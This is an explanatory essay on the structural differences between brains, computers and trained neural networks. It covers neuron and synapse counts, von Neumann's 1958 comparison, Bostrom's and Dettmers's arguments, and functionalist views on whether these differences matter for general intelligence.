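# Structural differences between brains and computers, and whether they matter for general intelligence

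## The brain, the computer and the trained network

Brains and computers both take in signals, combine them and store information, but they differ physically in almost every respect. Four differences bear on what either can learn to do: how densely the parts connect, how signals travel among them, how much the whole can store, and how long the hardware and its contents last. Neuroscientists, engineers and philosophers disagree about whether any of this matters for general intelligence, which is roughly the ability to learn and do most of what people can. The comparison is about as old as the electronic computer, but it now also includes the trained network. Most of today's artificial intelligence consists of trained networks, which are distinct from the computers that run them.

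### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and sends its own. Signals come in through branches called dendrites and go out along a fibre called the axon, which divides towards its end and can reach many other cells. A branch of the axon meets the next neuron at a synapse, a junction whose strength can change with learning. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025). It runs on about 20 watts, but this low power use is separate from the four differences above.

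The signal that travels down the axon is a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a millisecond. A neuron's spikes are all nearly the same size, so the neuron conveys intensity by how often it fires, and sometimes by the exact timing of its spikes. Maggots, for instance, have a neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs that fires faster the further the body stretches.

A spike in a mammal's brain runs down the axon and into all its branches, reaching a thousand or more synapses at nearly the same time. At each synapse it triggers the release of a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses a narrow gap and binds to the receiving cell. The type of synapse determines whether this raises or lowers the cell's voltage, and the synapse's strength determines by how much. In Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (2018), the Stanford neurobiologist Liqun Luo puts the fastest transmission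 of this kind at about a millisecond. The receiving neuron adds up the changes from all its synapses, which may number in the thousands, and fires a spike of its own if the total at the base of its axon crosses a threshold. The summing is analog, since the voltage varies continuously, but a spike either happens or does not, which is why McGill University's *Similarities and Differences Between the Brain and a Computer* classes the brain as both analog and digital.

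Each synapse stores its own strength and applies it in place, so the brain never has to fetch that strength from elsewhere during this sequence. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that use strengthens these pathways and disuse weakens them, and most neuroscientists now think that such changes underlie learning and memory.

### Transistors, processors and memory

A transistor is an electronic switch with three terminals. The voltage at one controls the current between the other two. A few transistors make a logic gate, which outputs a 1 or a 0 depending on the 1s and 0s it receives. Enough gates can be connected to make a circuit that adds or multiplies. A processor contains such circuits and a control unit, which reads instructions and activates the circuits in the right order.

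Most computers follow the von Neumann architecture, in which the processor is separate from the memory that holds both the data and the program. The mathematician John von Neumann set out this design in a 1945 report on a planned machine, the EDVAC, describing work by the engineers John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert. He borrowed a logical notation that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had devised in 1943 for networks of on-off neurons, and described the machine's parts with words such as "organ" and "neuron", according to Carleton College's account of his work.

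Fast memory is expensive, so designers arrange memory in levels. Registers inside the processor hold a handful of numbers and respond almost at once. Caches on the same chip hold more and take a little longer. Main memory holds billions of numbers but loses them when the power goes off. Flash drives and disks are slower still but keep their contents.

To multiply two numbers, a computer's control unit reads an instruction that gives the address of the first number in main memory. The computer copies that number over wires to a register, and copies the second number to another register in the same way. A circuit multiplies the two and puts the product in a register, and a later instruction writes it back to memory. Moving the numbers to and from memory often takes more time and energy than multiplying them. The circuit keeps no trace of either number afterwards, and it may next multiply numbers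 from an unrelated program.

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip with thousands of arithmetic circuits that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Engineers designed it to draw images, but it also suits neural networks, whose computation consists largely of multiplications that don't depend on one another's results.

### The network that runs on the machine

An artificial neural network is a program made of simple numerical units. Each unit multiplies every input by a number of its own, the weight of that connection, then adds up the results together with one further number, the bias, and passes the total through a simple function:

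y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Suppose a unit has inputs of 0.5 and 1.0, weights of 0.8 and −0.3, and a bias of 0.1. The total is 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.2. If f is the common function that turns negative totals into zero and leaves other totals unchanged, the unit's output is 0.2, which becomes an input to units in the next layer. Today's language models are transformers, a type of network in which each position in a text can also use information from the others.

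The weights and biases are the network's parameters. The largest models have more than a trillion of them, according to Clubic's French explainer *Un paramètre d’IA, qu’est-ce que c’est*. It adds that a parameter is a number, not an artificial neuron, and that no single parameter contains a fact such as the name of France's capital, which depends on the combined effect of many parameters.

Training sets the parameters. In *Of artificial intelligence, machine learning, and the human brain*, Agoston (2024) describes the process for a language model. The network starts with random weights, predicts words that the trainers have hidden in a text, and adjusts the weights until its predictions match the hidden words. The adjustment relies on backpropagation, a method from the 1980s for calculating how much each weight contributed to the error. After training, the weights stay fixed unless someone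 retrains all or part of the model (Tom's Hardware, *A primer on key AI LLM concepts*). The trained model is in effect a large file of numbers that any suitable computer can run.

### Two meanings of "the computer"

Someone who compares the brain with "the computer" may therefore mean the physical machine or the trained model running on it. These have different parts:

| | Brain | Physical computer | Trained network |
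|---|---|---|---|
| Basic unit | Neuron | Transistor | Artificial neuron, a step in a calculation |
| Connection | Synapse | Wire | Weight, a number in memory |
| Inputs per unit | About 1,000 on average | Three terminals in all, for input and output | As many as the designer chooses, often thousands |
| What learning changes | Mainly the strength of synapses | Bits in memory; the circuits stay the same | Parameters, during training |

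The connections in the right-hand column have no fixed physical counterpart. An artificial network is an abstract set of calculations that engineers program into silicon chips, according to Quanta Magazine. One weight usually takes up 16 bits, according to leerob's glossary entry *Parameters*, and the transistors that store those bits can later store other data, such as part of a photograph.

Many popular comparisons with the brain switch between the computer and the trained network. Even Luo's Nautilus article, which is more careful than most, does this. Early on, Luo compares neurons with transistors, noting that a transistor has only three connections while a neuron has about a thousand inputs and as many outputs. Towards the end, he compares the brain's adjustable connections to the weights in deep learning. Each comparison is sound on its own, but a transistor's three terminals don't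 limit how many connections an artificial network can have, because one artificial neuron can take input from thousands of others whatever chip it runs on.

Estimates of speed show how much the choice can matter. The same article puts the brain at about a thousand basic operations per second and a personal computer at 10 billion, which makes the brain 10 million times slower. But this compares a single neuron or synapse with a whole computer. If all 100 trillion synapses are counted, at a generous 100 signals a second each, the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second, a million times more than the computer. Luo goes on to explain the brain's performance by its parallelism, but a reader who remembers only the first ratio will wrongly conclude that the computer performs more operations per second than the whole brain.

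A synapse is part of both the brain's hardware and what the brain has learned, so a brain has no separate machine and model, unlike a computer running a trained network. Asking how long "the computer" lasts, or how much it holds, can therefore have two answers, one for the machine and one for the model, rather than the single answer it has for a brain.

### Von Neumann's comparison of 1958

Von Neumann returned to the subject at the end of his life. Yale had invited him to give its Silliman Lectures in spring 1956. He planned to write them at night and at dawn while serving on the Atomic Energy Commission, according to his widow Klara's preface, which the University of St Andrews reproduces in *Von Neumann Silliman lectures*. He fell ill and died in early 1957 without delivering them. The unfinished manuscript appeared in 1958 as *The Computer and the Brain*.

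Von Neumann compared neurons with the vacuum tubes and early transistors of his time. He estimated that a neuron needs about a hundredth of a second to respond and recover fully, while an electronic component needs between a millionth and a ten-millionth of a second, making the component 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. The gap has since grown, because processors now run at several billion cycles a second.

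Neurons were smaller than computer components and used less energy, by a factor of 100 million to a billion per component. Von Neumann concluded that natural systems tend to use many slow parts working at once, while engineered ones tend to use fewer, faster parts working more nearly one after another. The blog essay *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) notes that a conventional computer built from parts as slow as neurons would need eons to do what a brain does routinely. Von Neumann added that parallel and serial processing are not freely interchangeable, because some steps have to wait for the results of others, and running a parallel procedure in sequence requires extra memory for the intermediate results.

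This second contrast has narrowed greatly. Chips now hold billions of transistors, and the GPUs that run AI models do thousands of operations at once. McGill's description of a computer as a single processor that performs one operation at a time no longer fits this hardware.

Von Neumann had the most trouble explaining how the brain works with such low precision. Computers of the 1950s needed 10 or 12 decimal places because small errors early in a long calculation grow. Nerves convey quantities by the frequency of their spikes, which he thought was accurate to two or three decimal places at best, and he knew of no computing machine that could work reliably at that level. He inferred that the brain must use few steps in sequence, and he pointed to the retina, which reorganises the visual image in only three. The frequency code also tolerates errors well, since losing a spike barely alters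 the message, whereas losing a digit can ruin a number. Luo adds that neurons can recover some precision by averaging many inputs. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent inputs, so a cell that averages 100 inputs, each accurate to 1 part in 100, reaches about 1 part in 1,000.

Computers have become more like the brain in their numerical precision. They can still calculate to as many digits as anyone wants, but developers have found that trained networks do not need high precision. The usual 16-bit format carries about three decimal digits, similar to the precision von Neumann attributed to neurons. Tom's Hardware lists formats as small as 4 bits, which can represent sixteen different values.

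Von Neumann's treatment of memory is the weakest of the four because, as he admitted, nobody knew what the brain's memory physically consisted of. A large computer of the day held 100,000 to a million bits. For the brain he assumed 10 billion neurons, each taking in 14 bits a second over a life of 60 years, or about 2 billion seconds, with no true forgetting. The product is 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, cites this as an early estimate of the brain's memory, but it is the total that might flow in over a lifetime, on the assumption that all of it stays. Computer memory has since grown enough to hold a trillion parameters of 16 bits each, or 16 trillion bits, more than ten million times what the computers of von Neumann's day could hold.

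He also saw that it was unsettled which unit to count. If a neuron responds to particular combinations of its synapses and not merely to their number, then synapses are the right unit, and the brain has 10 to 100 times more working parts than a count of neurons suggests. Modern GPUs still separate memory from processor, a structural contrast with the brain that has hardly changed since he wrote. Rabaey (2022), in *Of Brains and Computers*, contrasts a brain that evolved to keep an organism alive with a computer that people built to solve mathematical functions, but argues that what they do may now be converging.

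### What counts as general intelligence

Psychologists used the phrase "general intelligence" long before AI researchers did. In mental testing, it refers to a statistical pattern: people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. In AI, the phrase usually concerns breadth of ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that the debate about machines has largely proceeded without reference to the literature on mental testing.

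General intelligence here means the ability to learn and perform well across most of the tasks that people can do. This is close to the second-highest level of generality in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which requires success across the majority of human cognitive domains; the highest level requires success in all of them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a similar standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and leaves out physical skills. A system without a body could still meet the definition used here, which requires only most tasks, but it could fail at fewer of the non-physical ones.

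*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so using humans as the standard measures the wrong thing. This is a fair point about the word "general", but a weaker objection to a comparison with brains, because the aim there is to explain what people can do. The definition also doesn't imply that people can do everything.

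The word "learn" matters more. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that a high test score shows skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data, and proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Under a definition based on performance alone, a model with frozen parameters could qualify on what it can already do, while a definition that includes learning also requires it to pick up new things and keep them. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5, a 2025 model that later ones have overtaken, it scored full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience.

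## Three views on whether the differences matter for general intelligence

People who accept this definition disagree about whether the physical differences between brains and computers affect which systems can meet it. Some think the differences favour machines, whose parts are faster and whose knowledge is easier to copy. Others think general intelligence depends on structure that brains have and computers lack. A third group thinks only the function a system computes matters, and that neurons and transistors are two ways of computing it. Many people combine these views. For instance, anyone who expects machines to overtake people must also think silicon can do the relevant part of what neurons do.

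Bray (2011), a physiologist at Cambridge, thought it rash to name any function that machines will never perform. He found it harder to say how closely their internal workings resemble a brain's, since engineers design most machines for efficiency. Good performance is therefore not evidence that a machine works like a brain, and a machine that works differently may still perform well.

### The differences favour machines

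The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for machines in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. He begins with apes. Fairly small changes in brain volume and wiring separate people from chimpanzees, yet people have achieved vastly more. Computers permit much larger changes in both size and design, so Bostrom expects the consequences to be larger too. He lists five advantages of hardware:

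| Advantage | Brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the parts | Neurons peak at about 200 Hz | A microprocessor runs at about 2 GHz |
| Speed of internal signals | 120 metres a second at most | 300 million metres a second, using light |
| Number of parts | Somewhat under 100 billion neurons | Expandable up to very high physical limits |
| Storage | Four or five items in working memory; about a billion bits in the long term, on one estimate | A cheap smartphone holds roughly a hundred times as many bits |
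| Reliability and lifespan | Noisy neurons, fatigue after hours, decay after decades | More reliable transistors, no fatigue |

A computer's parts are 10 million times faster than a brain's. Because its parts are so slow, Bostrom argues, a brain can perform at most about a hundred sequential steps per second, so it has to do a great many things at once. That suits pattern recognition, but many important algorithms are hard to split into parts that run at the same time. He argues that a mind that combined the brain's pattern recognition with fast sequential steps could do many tasks far more efficiently.

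The speed of internal signals limits how large a brain can be and still work as one unit. Suppose any two points in it must exchange a message and a reply within 10 milliseconds. A nerve signal travels 60 centimetres in half that time, so the brain has to fit inside a ball 60 centimetres across, which has a volume of 0.11 cubic metres. Bostrom puts the limit for an electronic system at 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet.

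The skull and the body's energy supply also limit the number of neurons, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse and use other machines connected by cable. Intelligence doesn't depend only on the number of neurons, though. Bostrom himself notes that a sperm whale's brain is five times the size of a person's.

Bostrom warns that comparing human working memory directly with a computer's main memory would be misleading, and claims only that better hardware would allow a larger working memory. A mind that could hold more at once might intuitively grasp some relationships that people have to work through piece by piece. Noise also forces a brain to spread one bit of information over several neurons, and a machine with reliable parts could avoid some of that redundancy. Bostrom acknowledged in 2014 that the brain's total computing power still compared well with that of computers, although the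 best supercomputers had come within the range of plausible estimates for the brain.

Bostrom's five software advantages belong to the trained model more than to the machine. People can edit a program and test the result, which is much harder with living tissue. They can also copy it quickly and exactly, whereas a child does not inherit what its parents learned. Copies with the same goal would avoid the conflicts that hamper human groups. They could also pool what they learn. A billion copies that synchronised every hour would each have whatever any of them had learned in the previous hour. Bostrom adds that this requires a common format, so machines of different designs could not simply swap memories. Lastly, designers might give an artificial mind specialised parts for engineering or programming, similar to the dedicated machinery in the brain that lets people see without effort.

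The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose father died of a heart attack at 57, described a person to *Rolling Stone* as a software program for which "we have no backup", according to the book *Machines of Loving Grace*. Without a backup, the software is lost when the hardware fails.

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) presented a similar list two years before Bostrom's book. Kaj Sotala was a research associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Uploads are human minds copied into software. His list covers hardware, self-improvement and cooperation, and adds the handicaps of human thinking, such as the habit of answering an easier question in place of a hard one.

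Some of the advantages he describes are modest but accumulate. A mind that ran 10% faster than a person would gain more than an extra month of thinking each year. A person takes two or three decades to become productive, and raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years. A copy of a digital mind would cost only the hardware to run it. Better algorithms can also matter more than better hardware. On one benchmark for production planning, performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with hardware contributing a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms about 43,000.

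Sotala was also explicit about what might prevent these gains. Computers have increasingly become more powerful by adding processors, and Amdahl's law limits what that can achieve. If a fraction f of a program's work can run in parallel on n processors, the program speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

A program that can do 95% of its work in parallel runs about 20 times faster on 1,000 processors, because the remaining 5% still takes as long as before. Extra processors might therefore not make a digital mind think faster, though they might let it consider more things at once. Sotala's other reservation is that most of the advantages he lists assume that a digital mind's software is easy to understand and modify. If intelligence is a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it, improving it could be slow and difficult.

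Both lists also apply only to a machine that already has a mind something like a person's. They describe what such a machine could gain from its hardware and software. The opposing view starts from the objection that these advantages, such as the speed of light in a cable, are no reason to think that anyone can build the machine.

### General intelligence needs a brain's structure

The strong form of this view holds that no computer without the relevant structure can reach general intelligence. The weak form holds that such a computer could do so, but more slowly or with more computation, energy or data. Writers often switch between the two forms, and arguments for the strong form sometimes support only the weak one.

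Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's prediction of a "singularity" by 2045 in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. The singularity is a point at which machine intelligence exceeds human abilities and the future becomes unpredictable. Kurzweil relied on the exponential growth of computing power, and Allen and Greaves answered that software matters as well. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that getting the software would require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. They thought a detailed understanding unlikely by 2045.

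The reason was what Allen and Greaves called the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it, and their theories become more complicated. knoxa's *Existential risk from AI* reproduces the passage, in which Allen and Greaves also observe that major insights arrive irregularly and sometimes force scientists to reconsider what they thought was settled. Their main example was neuroscience. In a, passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they say that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons.

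Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* reports the neuroscientist Christof Koch's estimate of how long it would take to work out the interactions within a network of 2 million neurons. He estimated about 10 million years, even allowing for the growth of computing power under Moore's law, the steady increase in the number of transistors on a chip. His estimate left out the proteins and other cells that interact with each neuron. But Koch also suggested that if brains have modules, like the groups of components in engineered circuits, researchers may not have to examine every interaction.

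The complexity brake slows people's understanding, so it delays machine intelligence only if developers need that understanding first. Allen and Greaves wrote that nobody could create the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. This premise is now weaker, because developers can train a model without knowing what each parameter contributes. Allen and Greaves also allowed that a singularity might happen one day, so they held the weak form of the view.

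Business Today's *How 1.4 Petabytes of data from a brain speck can ‘mass humble’* reports a commentator's view that AI laboratories should take a lesson from researchers at Harvard and Google, who spent ten years mapping one cubic millimetre of human brain. The commentator said this was more to recognise the brain's complexity than to diminish AI's progress. The map does not show how much of that complexity a machine would have to copy.

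Dettmers (2015) tried to answer that question with an estimate. Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, argued that a neuron is much more than one unit of an artificial network. Its dendrites can produce local pulses of their own, called dendritic spikes, which may or may not lead the whole cell to fire. He compared this with a convolutional network, a kind of artificial network that recognises images by passing small filters over them, and concluded that a single neuron does the work of an entire small network. His estimate of the brain's computation per second multiplies the number of neurons, 200 time steps a second, 10,000 synapses per neuron and 250 dendritic branches, with a factor of 5 for recent history at the synapses and another 5 at the branches:

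8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (250 × 5) ≈ 1.075 × 10²¹

Dettmers treated this estimate as a lower bound because it leaves out gene regulation, the brain's non-neuronal cells and much else. The fastest computer of July 2013 performed 0.58 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in practical use, nearly 2 million times fewer than the estimate. Dettmers concluded that a singularity was unlikely this century.

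Dettmers rejected the idea that better algorithms could do the same work with less computation. He called it arrogant, given that nobody knows how the brain learns. He also argued that the brain probably wastes little, because neurons use a lot of energy and animals seem to have about as many as their diet can support. Evolution should therefore have made each neuron as useful as possible. In response to the argument that aeroplanes fly well without a bird's complicated anatomy, he agreed that nobody has to copy every detail, but asked how to decide which ones matter.

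Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, criticized the estimate in *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near* (2021). The formula pairs every synapse with every branch of the neuron, although any one branch has only a minority of them. Byrnes thought a simulation could process the synapses first and then combine the results branch by branch, so the numbers for synapses and branches should be added, not multiplied. He thought it could also store the neuron's current state instead of revisiting every combination of recent moments, and skip most synapses, since most are silent most of the time. Together these changes reduce the figure by a factor of about 50,000, though Byrnes didn't offer the result as his own estimate. The estimate's inputs are also inconsistent. Ten thousand synapses for each of 86 billion neurons makes 860 trillion synapses, but Dettmers's post gives the adult brain about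 10 trillion.

A reader commenting on the same page raises a more basic objection. The computation needed to simulate a brain is an upper bound on what human-level AI needs, since simulating a brain would be one way to build it. To show that computers can't reach human-level intelligence, Dettmers needs a lower bound that holds for every method. He tries to provide one with his evolutionary argument, but evolution was optimising a brain that was made of cells, had to fit in a skull and ran on a limited diet, so its solution need not be the most efficient one for a chip.

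Dettmers later moved to the strong form. Byrnes quotes him as believing that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "will be physically impossible with classical computers". In an online comment, Dettmers argued that the brain, on about 20 watts, packs more computation into a small space than any silicon device ever will. He said a chip that dense would overheat, and even with perfect cooling nobody could manufacture it reliably. He returned to what he calls the physical reality of computation in a December 2025 post, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. Its main complaint, reproduced in Appel's *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (2025), is that people in the San Francisco Bay Area and in Oxford discuss superintelligence as an abstract idea and forget that "computation is physical".

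That is a fair warning against extrapolating a curve without considering what the hardware would be. But it doesn't show that machines can't reach general intelligence, because a computer doesn't have to fit inside a skull or run on 20 watts. Energy efficiency may affect when they reach it more than whether they can. *Brain Efficiency* argues that if brains fall short of the practical physical limits by a factor of a million, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after matching them. If brains are already close to those limits, hardware would match them only near the end of its improvement and would have little room to go further.

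In *The brain is not a computer*, the philosopher Olkowski argues for a strong claim on different grounds. She holds that the brain's signalling is too chemical, too slow and too bound up with the body to reduce to binary logic. But her main subject is consciousness, which she traces to the brainstem and emotion, and a system might conceivably learn and perform well without being conscious. Binary computers can also represent continuous quantities, such as air pressure, which meteorologists model to whatever precision they need.

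In *AI versus the human brain*, James Stone (2024), a visiting professor at the University of Sheffield, counts about 600 trillion synapses in the brain. That is six times Quanta's figure and, he suggests, 300 times the number of connections in the model he calls ChatGPT-4. He doubts that size explains everything, since bees do complex things with very small brains. He puts more weight on change over time. A biological neuron's response depends on what it has received recently, whereas a typical artificial neuron's output depends only on its current inputs. Stone also thinks a language model has more in common with a brick than with a brain once a conversation ends, because the model stops completely while a brain stays active.

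Stone is right that a single artificial neuron keeps no record of the recent past, but a language model does have such a record, because it takes the conversation so far, including its own words, as input while it generates text. The model stops between conversations because of how people choose to run it, and a program could call it continuously. Stone's examples of poor reasoning, such as a mistake about what a theorem is, come from systems that later ones have surpassed. Ongoing activity is still a difference between brains and language models, but Stone does not show that general intelligence requires it.

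Many neuroscientists hold the weak form or something weaker. Quanta Magazine presents the brain's diversity of cells and complexity of connections only as a possible guide to better AI. It features work by Jie Mei and Srikanth Ramaswamy on neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that alter how whole groups of neurons respond. According to *AI Meets Neuroscience*, from Mei's university in Austria, IT:U, these chemicals act over seconds to hours and help the brain adapt to new demands, and the researchers are modelling them in artificial networks. If that works, the brain's structure will have contributed something useful to software running on an ordinary computer.

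Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *AI, embodiment and neuroscience* (2026) reports a range of opinions within the field. One neuroscientist thought modern AI already resembles the brain more than people suppose, at least for some tasks. Another said that computers have no goals of their own. A third pointed out that people don't need vast amounts of data to learn a language or understand their surroundings. This is good evidence for the weak form, since it concerns how much data learning requires, but it doesn't show whether people need less because of the structure of the brain, having a body, or what evolution built in before birth.

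### Only the function counts

Different materials can carry out the same function, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Springs, pendulums and quartz crystals, for example, can all keep time. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (Piccinini, 2025) gives examples from computing. Engineers have built the same arrangement of logic gates from vacuum tubes, electromechanical relays and integrated circuits. Analog computers, which represent values as continuously varying physical quantities, can perform integration with balls that roll on a disc or with electronic amplifiers. If thinking is also a function of this kind, brains carry it out and silicon might be able to as well.

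A 1936 result by the mathematician Alan Turing strengthens this case. Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one at a time, following a fixed table of rules. He then showed that one such machine can imitate any other if its tape starts with a coded description of that other machine. This property is called universality, and ordinary computers have it too, apart from the limit on their memory. So if the part of a brain's activity that produces intelligent behaviour is computable, a computer with enough memory can compute it without dendrites or neurotransmitters.

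The activity might not meet the condition of being computable. Piccinini notes that some authors have speculated that brains can compute things no Turing machine can, but he adds that nobody has proposed a mechanism for this or found evidence that people have such powers. He also points out that brains are finite. Without pen and paper or some other outside store, a brain has no more computing capacity than a very large finite-state automaton, a device that moves among a fixed number of internal states. People can follow any instructions they can memorise, but they run out of memory quickly.

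The psychologist Gary Marcus (2015) applied this way of thinking to the three objections he heard most often in a newspaper article, *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer*. The first objection is that brains work in parallel and computers in series. Marcus replied that desktop computers had always done several things at once, and that multicore processors and GPUs were taking this further. The second is that brains are analog and computers digital. He replied that many early computers were analog, that digital switches are made from analog components, and that nobody yet knows which description fits the brain. The third is that only brains have emotions. He replied that emotions may also result from computation. The amygdala, a region involved in emotion, appears to take in signals, combine them and send out others, much like the rest of the brain.

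Marcus and two colleagues had suggested the field-programmable gate array as a starting point for understanding the brain, which he did not think resembles a laptop. This chip is made of many small blocks that engineers can configure separately for arithmetic, signal processing or looking things up. The brain might likewise combine a set of basic operations, such as retrieving a memory or sending information from one region to another. Marcus also used the aeroplane analogy, which works better here than in the exchange over Dettmers's estimate. Aeroplanes and birds fly differently, but both obey the laws of lift and drag, and Marcus saw no reason why the laws of computation shouldn't apply to brains.

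Marcus's replies refute the claim that a brain cannot be a computer of any kind. They are less effective against the claim that the brain is a special kind of computer whose design makes it intelligent. Marcus partly agrees with this second claim, since he wants neuroscientists to find out what kind of computer the brain is.

Piccinini's paper concerns the "language of thought", the hypothesis that thinking uses sentence-like symbols inside the head, and especially the version that the philosopher Jerry Fodor made famous, in which the brain handles these symbols much as a digital computer does. Supporters often argued by elimination. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a simple two-layer network cannot compute XOR, whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Digital computers and people can both do this easily, which seemed to count in favour of the digital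 account. But the proof rules out only that type of network. Other networks, and devices that nobody has thought of yet, might also compute XOR. In general, many inner structures can produce the same outward behaviour, so we cannot tell from behaviour alone which of them the brain has.

This supports the functional view up to a point. If many structures can produce the same behaviour, the brain's structure may be only one route to general intelligence. But then a machine that performs like a person doesn't necessarily work like one inside, which is Bray's distinction again. Piccinini also does not treat hardware as irrelevant. He places the architecture, meaning the arrangement of components that process and store information, between the physical parts and the algorithm. Transistors, for example, must be connected in the right way to perform a particular computation. Hardware limits the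 possible architectures, and the architecture limits the algorithms it can run.

A digital computer can imitate an architecture unlike its own. Two readers of Piccinini's draft suggested that the brain might do the same, with a digital symbol processor running on top of its neurons. He replied that this requires stored programs and memory addresses, which he argues brains lack. Computers have both, which is how a chip can run an artificial neural network. We therefore can't determine what that network can do from a list of differences between chips and brains.

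Turing proved that a universal machine can compute whatever another machine can, given enough time and an endless tape, but he did not prove that it can do so quickly. Suppose Dettmers were right that one second of brain activity takes 10²¹ operations. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would need 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes, to reproduce it. The computer would carry out the same function, but too slowly to hold a conversation. A program may also need more memory than any real computer has.

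Learning is the largest gap in the argument from universality. Turing's result applies once someone has the right program, but it does not show how to find that program or how much data or experience the search would take. This omission is serious if general intelligence is defined to include learning. Universality is a good answer to the claim that silicon could never do what a brain does, even in principle, but it does not address the claim that a machine with the wrong structure would learn too slowly, or cost too much, to be worth building.

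### Where the facts could decide

Much of this dispute depends on facts that people can investigate, such as how much of the brain's complexity takes part in thinking. If a single neuron computes as much as a small network, a count of neurons or synapses understates what a machine has to match. If a few simple rules capture most of what a neuron contributes, Dettmers's estimate is far too high and much of the complexity brake applies to details that engineers can ignore.

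The 10 million-fold speed advantage that Bostrom attributes to computers helps most with long chains of steps. Its value therefore depends on how much of general intelligence needs such chains, and on how well a GPU can handle the rest when it has to fetch weights from memory.

Estimates of the brain's storage differ so widely that they may not measure the same thing. Bostrom cites an estimate of a billion bits, which is one bit for every 100,000 synapses in a brain with 100 trillion. Either the brain uses its synapses very wastefully, or the estimate describes what a person can recall rather than what the brain could hold.

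According to both the functional view and the case for machines, software can outlive any one computer. The brain has no backup, but this may not be purely a handicap. Geoffrey Hinton, who uses the term "mortal" for computation that cannot outlive its hardware, has linked it to energy savings, and Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston have proposed it as a foundation for brain-like machines.

The record of AI, including the results of 2025 and 2026, bears most directly on the strong claim that a brain's structure is necessary for general intelligence, because one counterexample would refute it. A system with no dendrites, neuromodulators or activity between tasks would be a counterexample if it learned and performed well across most of what people can do. The weak claim would still hold if that system needed far more data or energy than a person does.

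## Network complexity, from wiring to single neurons

The simplest way to compare the complexity of a brain and a machine is to count their parts and connections. These counts are useful, but they leave out how the connections are arranged and how much computation each part does by itself.

### Neurons, synapses, transistors and parameters

The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study by Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues. They broke down the brains of four men into a liquid full of loose cell nuclei, stained the nuclei that came from neurons, and counted them in samples. The brains had an average of 86.1 billion neurons, give or take about 8 billion. About 69 billion of these were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. The cerebral cortex, which handles much of perception, language and reasoning, had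 only about 16 billion.

Nobody has counted the synapses in a whole human brain. In 2003 Bente Pakkenberg and colleagues estimated from electron microscope samples that the neocortex, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex, has about 150 trillion. Estimates for the whole brain usually range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Dettmers's figure of 10,000 synapses per neuron implies a total near the top of that range. Ten thousand is reasonable for a large cell in the cortex, but most of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which receive only about four excitatory inputs each. The true total is therefore probably nearer the bottom of the range.

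A connectome allows a more direct count of synapses. Researchers cut preserved tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 523 million synapses. The project also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse was alive. The cubic millimetre of human cortex that Harvard and Google mapped has about 150 million synapses. Human cortex fills roughly half a litre, or 500,000 cubic millimetres, so at that density it would have 75 trillion synapses, half of Pakkenberg's estimate. That is fairly good agreement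 for a single fragment from one person.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that several complete connectomes of adult flies existed by September 2025. Teams had also imaged whole brains of larval zebrafish but were still correcting the tracing. The cost per neuron had fallen from about $16,500 for the first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, to about $100 for the zebrafish. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Most connectomes also lack information about the molecules at each synapse, which affect its strength, so a complete wiring diagram is not enough to determine what the circuit computes.

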